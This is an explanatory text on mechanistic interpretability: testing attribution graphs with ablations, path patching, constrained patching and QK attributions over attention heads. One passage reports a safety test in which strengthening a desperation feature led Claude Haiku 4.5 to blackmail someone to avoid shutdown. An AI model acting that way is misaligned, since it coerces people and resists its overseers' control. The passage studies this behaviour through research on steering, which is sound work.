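Attribution rules divide the credit for what a model did on one run. To check whether a path works the same way in the original model, researchers change a feature in that model, let the change propagate through the rest of it, and compare the result with the prediction from the path weights. This comparison needs care because the direct and indirect effects of a change may not add up to its total effect, and some predictions hold by construction.

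### Effects defined as interventions

Let $Y(x, z)$ be the outcome when a cause has the value $x$ and a mediator has the value $z$, and let $Z(x)$ be the value the mediator takes by itself when the cause is $x$. If the cause changes from $x^*$ to $x$, Pearl defines its effects as

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect:} \quad & Y(x, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*)) \\
\text{natural direct effect:} \quad & Y(x, Z(x^*)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*)) \\
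\text{natural indirect effect:} \quad & Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))
\end{aligned}$$

In an ablation, $x^*$ is a feature's recorded activation and $x$ is zero. The direct effect is the change in the output when the feature is set to zero and every mediating feature keeps its recorded activation. The indirect effect is the change when the feature keeps its recorded activation and the mediating features take the activations they would have had if the feature were zero.

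Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, so it has a total effect. But the drug would do nothing without aspirin, so its natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the drug's natural indirect effect is zero too. Neither effect includes the cure, because the cure requires both the drug and aspirin.

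An older definition guarantees that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland proposed it in 1992 to ask what fraction of a treatment's effect bypasses a given mediator. They measured the indirect effect with the cause already changed, as $Y(x, Z(x)) - Y(x, Z(x^*))$. The drug then has a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect equal to the whole cure. This split is partly a convention, because one could just as well measure the direct effect with the mediator already changed. The total effect on the patient would be the same, but the whole cure would count as direct.

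A researcher can rerun a language model from exactly the same state as often as needed. This avoids a problem that makes natural effects hard to measure in medicine, where doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

In the worked graph with four paths, the source $s$ contributes 1.12 to the target logit, 0.60 of it directly. The mediating features $m_1$ and $m_2$ each have an activation of 2.0, and 0.4 of $m_1$'s activation comes from another node. If we set $s$ to zero, $m_1$ falls to 0.4 and the input to $m_2$ falls to 0.2. If both features stay on, the logit drops by 1.12, as the path weights imply. But if $m_2$ has a threshold of 0.5, it switches off. It would otherwise have subtracted $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ from the logit, so the logit drops by only 1.00. The direct effect is still 0.60, so its share of the drop rises from 54% to 60%.

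The direct and indirect effects add up in this case because the logit is a plain sum of its inputs. They may not if the target is a feature with a threshold. Suppose the target $t$ has an activation of 1.4 and a threshold of 0.9. Removing only the direct input leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold, so $t$ falls by the full 1.4. Removing only the indirect input leaves 1.0, so $t$ falls by 0.4. Removing both also switches $t$ off, so the total effect is 1.4, although the two separate effects add up to 1.8.

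### Path patching

To measure a direct effect in a real model, one has to stop everything in between from reacting. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a technique for this called path patching. They wanted to know how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To measure how much one attention head acts directly on a later part of the model, the receiver, they used a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names. The method takes four forward passes:

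1. Run the model on the second sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the second sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, insert the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it react normally.

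The drop in the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shows how much the path matters. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of sentences. With the final residual stream as the receiver, they found that three late heads raised the difference substantially and two others lowered it. The three attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The researchers then repeated the procedure with these heads as receivers, and kept working backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads.

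Wang and colleagues use a different definition of "direct" from the one used for attribution graphs. They count a path as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through MLPs. A path can therefore be direct by only one of the two definitions.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The paths that supposedly matter receive the real text, and all others receive a different text. This is equivalent to what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. If the chosen paths fully explain the behaviour, the output stays the same. The score is

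$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other paths replaced}}{\text{average change with all paths replaced}}.$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, in which a model that has already seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". They studied two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, and set the zero point of the scale at the change from replacing only the paths through those heads. The paths in the simplest textbook account explained 28% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Even with the addition of paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, the account explained only 49%.

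### Isolating a single path

Testing an edge measures the combined effect of all the paths that share it, rather than the effect of a single path. If a researcher changes what one component sends to another, the second component's output changes too, and this change spreads along every route onward. In the worked graph, cutting the edge from $s$ to $m_1$ lowers the logit by 1.12, which is the sum of one path's contribution of 1.60 and another's of −0.48.

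Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate one path by passing a change along it step by step. For a path from $a$ through $b$ and $c$ to the output, let $x$ be each component's original input and $f$ the function it computes. The changes in their outputs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta m_a &= -f_a(x_a) \\
\Delta m_b &= f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b) \\
\Delta m_c &= f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c).
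\end{aligned}$$

Only the last change, $\Delta m_c$, reaches the final residual stream. Components off the path receive none of the changes. In a variant of the method, the first step replaces the output of $a$ with its output on a second prompt instead of removing it.

In the worked graph, removing the four paths one at a time changes the logit by −0.60, −1.60, +0.60 and +0.48, which are the path effects with their signs reversed. These changes add up to −1.12, but removing all four paths together changes the logit by only −1.00, because $m_2$ crosses its threshold only when it loses both inputs from $s$. So even if single-path tests confirm every path effect, adding the effects can give the wrong prediction for removing the source.

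There are far too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and work backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when a component's inputs cancel, because removing an input that strongly suppresses the component may change its output by more than the output's current size.

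On the task with Mary and John, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark for finding circuits, where a higher performance ratio is better:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| IPE, using a second prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 |
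| Patching single edges | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.28 |

With a second prompt, IPE nearly matched edge patching on GPT-2 Small, but on Qwen-2.5 it did little better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model. They also had to add up the scores of all the paths that use each edge, because the benchmark scores edges, and this discards the information about individual paths that distinguishes the method.

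A different way to separate paths is to rewrite the MLP itself. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, split an MLP's response to two inputs into its response to each one alone plus a compensation term:

$$\text{mlp}(u + v) = \text{mlp}(u) + \text{mlp}(v) + \text{compensation}.$$

For a single ReLU unit with inputs of 2 and −1, the separate responses are 2 and 0, but the combined response is 1, so the compensation term is −1. The decomposition is exact, but the compensation term belongs to neither path because it arises only from their combination, like the cure in Pearl's example. When the researchers removed the paths they had identified for a skill such as copying a repeated pattern, GPT-2 Small lost its original prediction on almost every example. Removing 500 random paths from the same circuits did much less damage.

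### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that removing the feature by subtracting its contribution at each layer during a forward pass can count the same effect twice. In the Copenhagen example, a CLT feature wrote 2.0 units of "Copenhagen" to the output of the first MLP and 1.6 to that of the second. In the original model, the second MLP produced its 1.6 in response to the first MLP's output. Once the researcher subtracts the 2.0, the second MLP writes nothing, so subtracting another 1.6 leaves the stream at −1.6 instead of zero.

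Constrained patching avoids this. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP in it should output after the change, and fix the outputs at those values so the MLPs can't change them further. Later layers respond normally, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

The method can't capture a feature's entire effect. Suppose a feature in layer 1 is changed over layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 will respond, but its response can't affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 because those outputs are fixed. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every later MLP output, leaving none of the model's own response to test. The researcher has to choose where the range ends, and the measured effect depends on this choice.

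Iterative patching, the alternative, recalculates the features within the range one layer at a time, so it includes the knock-on effects of the change. However, the transcoder computes these effects, not the original MLPs. Errors also build up because the method encodes and decodes the features again at each layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it makes a more precise change.

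### Why a direct edge is almost certain to pass

Suppose a graph contains the path $A \to B \to C$, and a researcher suppresses $A$ in the original model. With attention patterns fixed, the change reaches $B$ through the same decoder vectors, attention heads and encoder vector that determined the weight of the edge from $A$ to $B$. Ameisen and colleagues point out that $B$ is therefore nearly certain to respond as the graph implies. This response is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where $B$ reads the residual stream.

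Checking whether $C$ also changes is the informative test, because $C$ changes only if the original MLPs respond to the change in $B$ roughly as the transcoder does. In the Dallas experiment, the drop in "Texas" after the suppression of "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence. The drop in "say Austin" and the switch to other state capitals are much stronger evidence, because they depend on how the original model responds to the missing "Texas" signal.

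This also limits what an experiment can show about the split between direct and indirect effects. A direct path to a logit will almost always pass the test, even if the transcoder has missed an intermediate step. To check whether an apparently direct effect is really direct, one would have to look for later parts of the original model that respond to the change and affect the logit.

### How well graphs predict the effects of ablation

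Case studies test a few paths that researchers found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also used constrained patching to ablate every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, and measured how far each ablation shifted the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence on the output, which includes both direct and indirect paths, predicted the shift best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the logit and then by its activation. Including indirect paths improved the prediction, which is good evidence that the indirect paths in the graphs correspond to something in the model.

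They then tested pairs of features by ablating one and measuring the relative change in the other's activation. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72, where 1 means both rank all pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a high influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse. Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on their image model, using 86 targets from their case studies, and reported comparable agreement.

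The correlation of 0.72 supports using influence for ranking, but it is weaker evidence about path shares. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the effects have the right size, and Ameisen and colleagues ignored the effects' signs because influence is unsigned. Some of the agreement must come from pairs joined by strong direct edges, which are nearly certain to pass the test.

A stricter test measures mechanistic faithfulness by comparing how the internal states of the local replacement model and the original respond to the same change. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the lengths of the two vectors. So at this distance, most of the error seems to come from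 the direction of the response rather than its size.

The agreement gets much worse over later layers. The response's direction drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalisation denominators are fixed, so they can't grow to dampen a large change as they do in the original model. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and smaller errors after one layer, but their errors grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

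Paths that span many layers are therefore the least reliable, and their numbers are less reliable than the claim that they exist. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". In most of their case studies, they changed whole groups of features at once and checked whether the activity of other groups rose or fell. They also typically chose the layer range with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

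### Oversized changes

Researchers reversed or multiplied activations in the case studies because setting features to zero often has too little effect to change a model's answer. In the acronym experiment, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group hardly affected the logit for "DAG", but multiplying its activation by −5 had a larger effect. That group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six. Ameisen and colleagues think large factors are needed because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features do what the graph implies.

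The size of the change can alter the split between direct and indirect effects. In the worked graph, suppose again that $m_2$ has a threshold of 0.5, and that the threshold of $m_1$ is below 0.4. The table shows how far the logit falls for different values of $s$:

| New value of $s$ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 60% |
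| −2 (factor of −1) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 60% |
| −10 (factor of −5) | 3.60 | 0.80 | 4.40 | 82% |

The direct effect grows in proportion to the change, but the indirect effect stops growing once both mediating features are off. A strong intervention meant to reveal a path through intermediate features may therefore mostly measure the direct path. Amplifying $s$ instead would avoid this limit, though it could activate features that were inactive in the original run.

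### Compensation and redundancy

An ablation can also have a small effect because other parts of the model compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that don't normally copy the name began copying it. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads. The drop in performance after an ablation can therefore be smaller than what the disabled components contributed in the original run, which is what an attribution graph shows.

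Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains that philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the effect and prevents a second from contributing, though the second would have been sufficient alone. Ablating components one at a time finds only the first. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act together, as in the earlier example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and single ablations find neither. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several components often simply add up.

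It's also possible for A to affect B and B to affect C without A affecting C overall. In a standard example that Mueller retells, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder's indirect effect, through ducking, cancels its harmful direct effect. A feature can likewise have strong paths to a logit but no total effect on it, so the paths may exist even if ablating the feature leaves the logit unchanged. Testing the paths requires changing the mediating features separately.

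Mueller recommends treating each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, and inferring that the first node in a chain affects the last only when all the information between them has to pass through the middle node. Mueller also recommends ablating components in combination and activating them on prompts where they are normally off. Activating them, as in the experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California", can reveal a cause that is sufficient but not necessary.

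Looking only for effects on the output can also miss steps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open model, contained a feature for the next item in a sequence but nothing that activated it. Mueller ran the same method again with this feature as the target instead of the logits. The new circuit led from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then to features for increasing sequences. The model builds the feature through these steps, which had too little effect on the output to appear in the first circuit.

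### Predicting which features will steer a model

Interventions can also test whether a feature's connections say anything about its role beyond the current prompt. Raw virtual weights are a poor guide because of interference. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often and how strongly the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

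Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the virtual weight between two features by the source feature's average activation. This average counts tokens more heavily when the target feature is strongly active. A virtual weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes zero, and a virtual weight of 0.1 becomes 0.3 if the source's weighted average activation is 3. TWERA leaves out connections through attention heads, and it gives a connection a score of zero if one feature always switches the other off.

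Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used TWERA to tell apart features that look alike, such as two of the "green" features active on the question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. According to TWERA, the first led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second led to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

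Goel and colleagues then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. The researchers varied the order of the features and the information given about each. They converted the rank of the correct feature to a scale from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), on which guessing would average 0.5.

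| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the groups were deliberately made up of features with similar descriptions. Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens, but even the best result was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. With only 10 groups, the exact differences are uncertain, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

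The same approach helped in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Several features related to desperation looked alike, but only one had downstream features that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Of these features, only that one led the model to blackmail when strengthened.

### Interference weights

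Interference weights complicate predictions of this kind. These are the useless or harmful connections that would remain even between perfect features. Turner and colleagues studied them in a one-layer transformer small enough to examine in detail. It had 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

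Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities on average, and its helpfulness is how much worse the model predicts text without it. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. The weight to "utions" is large, but other paths keep that token's probability close to zero whenever "IN" appears. Its effectiveness is therefore about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative.

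Predicting the effects of "IN" from its raw virtual weights would thus put "utions" first. Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" to second place and leaves only plausible upper-case continuations near the top. TWERA approximates effectiveness with less computation, which helps explain why it was useful for predicting the effects of steering. But it measures how strongly one feature acts on another, not how much of that effect reaches the output.

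Filtering only partly solves the problem. Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by 0.01 nats per token, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave far too many to read one by one.

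Interference also limits what a successful intervention proves. Removing the connection from "IN" to "utions" would lower the logit for "utions" exactly as the connection's weight implies. This would confirm that the connection has an effect, but not that it contributes to anything the model does well. Strong steering could make this problem worse by activating a feature in contexts where it is normally inactive. Connections that rarely matter in ordinary text could then affect the output, and TWERA would not reveal them because it counts only features that are active together in such text.

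## Effects that run through where the model attends

A feature can change a model's output by changing where an attention head looks. Attribution graphs have no edge for this effect because they hold every attention pattern at its recorded value. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that a head at position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ is what it copies from there, then a change in a feature changes the head's output by

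$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, u_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j.$$

The graph includes only the first sum, in which the content the head copies changes but the places it copies from do not. It omits the second, in which only the places change, and the third, which is nonzero only when both change. Mazur and colleagues accept the same omissions in their graphs of an image model.

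### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the logit. It shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had occurred earlier, but not why the model chose that word over the other earlier ones. The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism, called induction, in two-layer models, so the attribution graph explains less in this case than their older method did.

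The other failure is harder to fix by guessing. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers suspected that the features make the model attend to the correct option, but they couldn't test this with their graphs.

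The direct and indirect shares in a graph therefore describe only the part of an effect that runs through fixed attention patterns. Suppose an "Aunt" feature on the last token raises the logit for "Sally" by 0.3 directly and by 0.2 through other features, so its direct share is 60%. A head at that token gives the earlier "Sally" 90% of its attention, but would give it only 20% without the "Aunt" feature. If full attention to "Sally" would add 5 to the logit, the feature contributes another $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ by changing where the head attends. Its total effect is then 4.0, eight times what the graph shows.

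The corrected direct share depends on how we classify the missing 3.5. If the attention pattern counts as a mediator, the direct share is $0.3 / 4.0$, or 7.5%. If only features count as mediators, as in the definition used for attribution graphs, the 3.5 is also direct and the share is 95%.

Constrained patching, the usual test of an attribution graph, wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also keeps attention patterns at their original values. The graph and the test could agree perfectly even if both left out most of the feature's effect.

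### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where heads look. Before a head settles on an attention pattern, it computes a score for each pair of positions. The query position $i$ is where the head gathers information, and the key position $j$ is a place it might look. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

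$$s_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f^{(i)} v_f + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

Substituting this for both vectors and multiplying out gives

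$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f^{(i)}\, a_g^{(j)}\; v_f^T\, W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They add up exactly to the score if the normalisation before the head is treated as linear, as in ordinary attribution graphs. A positive term increases the head's attention to the key position, and a negative term reduces it.

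Each contribution to the attention score is a product involving two features' activations, so it is attributed to the pair. If a query-side feature has an activation of 2, a key-side feature has an activation of 3, and $v_f^T W_{QK} v_g$ is 0.4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score, and removing either feature removes all of it.

Many models also use rotary positional embeddings, which make the matrix depend on the distance between the two positions. Part of the attention score then reflects position rather than any feature. Kamath and colleagues leave this part for future work, although it probably matters for induction. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, the model may need to attend to the most recent one.

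### Connecting heads to edges

To explain an edge, one must also know which heads carry it. An edge between transcoder features several layers apart combines too many routes through heads to separate. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer and compute edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can contain a chain of heads. They call this checkpointing. Each edge is then the sum of a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

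$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(v_t^T\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s},$$

where $s$ is the source feature at position $p_s$, $t$ is the target feature at position $p_t$, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. Each term is one head's "loading" on the edge. The target's activation, $a_t$, scales all the loadings equally, so it doesn't affect their relative sizes. A researcher can find the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and then look up the feature pairs that made those heads attend there.

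Checkpointing loses some advantages of transcoders because autoencoders don't replace the MLPs. The MLP part of an edge is therefore no longer linear, and its weight may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues also tried learning features for the attention layers' outputs, which avoids this problem, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

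Checkpointing also changes which effects count as direct. If "Dallas" information written at layer 3 reaches layer 20 unchanged, a standard graph can show one direct edge, while a checkpointed graph shows a chain with one feature at each layer in between. Almost every effect in a checkpointed graph is indirect by the usual definition, so we can't compare the direct and indirect shares of an effect between the two kinds of graph.

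### Induction and opposites

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the output. Their attention scores come from two kinds of match, one for any name and one specifically for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the 3–10% of heads with high loadings compute their scores. This did not change what the heads would copy from "Sally", but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

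This intervention isolates the route that standard graphs omit. The scores were bound to change, just as the first response is bound to occur in tests of a direct edge, so the evidence is the change in the model's answer.

The researchers had to alter many heads because other heads compensated, much like the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many.

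Induction also requires an earlier step that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Kamath and colleagues found heads that carry information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it. In these heads, query-side features for first names match key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The information they write determines where later heads attend, so the path has two steps, the second of which runs through an attention pattern.

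When the aunt was called "Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently to the score. One paired "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other paired "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak. Kamath and colleagues say that even this account is greatly simplified and that they saw several other interactions.

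The model also completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", the word for "big". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show what reversed the meaning. A limited set of heads carried these edges, and "opposite" features on the query side helped direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict French synonyms of "small". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

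*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) supports this account with a model trained to use sparser attention. In that model, five late-layer attention components accounted for 80% of the attribution, by absolute value, on the edges from a group of "large" features to the "small" logit. The same analysis of the ordinary dense model produced a much more complicated circuit, so the sparse model's simpler circuit may partly reflect the extra training.

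### How a model picks the right option

QK attributions largely confirmed the suspected mechanism for multiple-choice questions. The heads that carry "B" to the output generally tend to attend to correct answers because of the bias on the query side. Features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency by matching "correct answer" features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

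In November 2025, Goel and colleagues used the same dictionary to study 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt also included a statement of harmful intent. "Harm detection" features on the key side interacted with "refusal" features on the query side to lower attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This result covers a whole dataset rather than one chosen prompt, and the explanation depends on negative QK attributions, which have no counterpart in a standard graph.

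The strongest example of what standard graphs miss is a pair of yes-or-no questions. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graphs for both questions, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the small differences between those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

The difference is in which attention heads carry the edges. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads", which attend to it when the colour doesn't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and pairing it with "red" does the reverse. The concordance heads turn their input into a feature for plausible properties, while the discordance heads turn similar input into a feature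 for discordant statements.

To test this, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature on the query side of these heads, which changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one of them is enough to make it count as wrong.

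The same heads seem to help check sums. When asked whether 18+5 is 23, the model used a feature for numbers 5 apart to check the "5". Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that it first calculated 23 and then compared it with the answer given. Someone looking for an intermediate feature for the correct sum might therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

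### Why tokens compete for attention

QK attributions explain a head's scores, but the head's output depends on its attention pattern. The softmax function turns scores into attention:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

A head's attention across all positions sums to 1, so one position can gain attention only if others lose it. Suppose a head gives options A, B and C scores of 1, 3 and 1, which puts 79% of its attention on B. If a "correct answer" feature pair accounts for 2 of B's 3 points, removing the pair would leave each option with 33%. If A and C instead had scores of −4, removing the pair would lower B's share only from 99.8% to 98.7%. If the pair added 2 to every option's score, removing it would leave the attention unchanged. The pair contributes 2 to B's score in all three cases.

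What the head copies from each place matters too. Let $c_j$ be the amount that full attention to position $j$ would add to a logit, and let $\bar{c} = \sum_j A_{ij} c_j$ be the head's current contribution. Small changes $\delta s_{ij}$ in the scores then change the logit by

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, \delta s_{ij}\, (c_j - \bar{c}).$$

Extra attention to a position raises the logit only if that position contributes more than the head's current average. A complete account of one attention pattern therefore has to include the tokens the head did not attend to. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for those tokens, including the negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

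The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 30-token prompt has 465 pairs of positions (counting each token with itself), which makes 4.65 million terms for a single head. Sorting them by size helps only if a few large ones dominate.

### Whether a head is the right unit

An explanation of one head can also mislead if several heads work together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information using a weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. In another experiment, one dictionary for the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many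 active features as separate dictionaries.

Jermyn and colleagues took these results as significant evidence of attention superposition, in which a single function is spread across heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspect that this happens, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The earlier results show that mixing heads gives a more compact description, but they don't identify a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

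A single head can also do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for examining what a head does across many texts, to study an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line. The same head also links the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual QK attributions suggested that it linked the tokens of all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. So a correct account of what a head does on one prompt may not predict what it does on another.

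The head that selects multiple-choice answers also helps the model classify sentiment and keep track of speakers in a dialogue. In each case, it seems to perform the same broad function of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and copying information from there. The features involved differ completely between tasks, so a list of feature pairs would make these look like separate mechanisms, but the head's key weights map many "relevant content" features close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single function but aren't fully convinced, partly because they can't yet describe that function precisely enough to test it.

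The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) may suit such heads better because it looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys align, instead of listing individual pairs. In language models, it found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding (keeping track of which items belong together).

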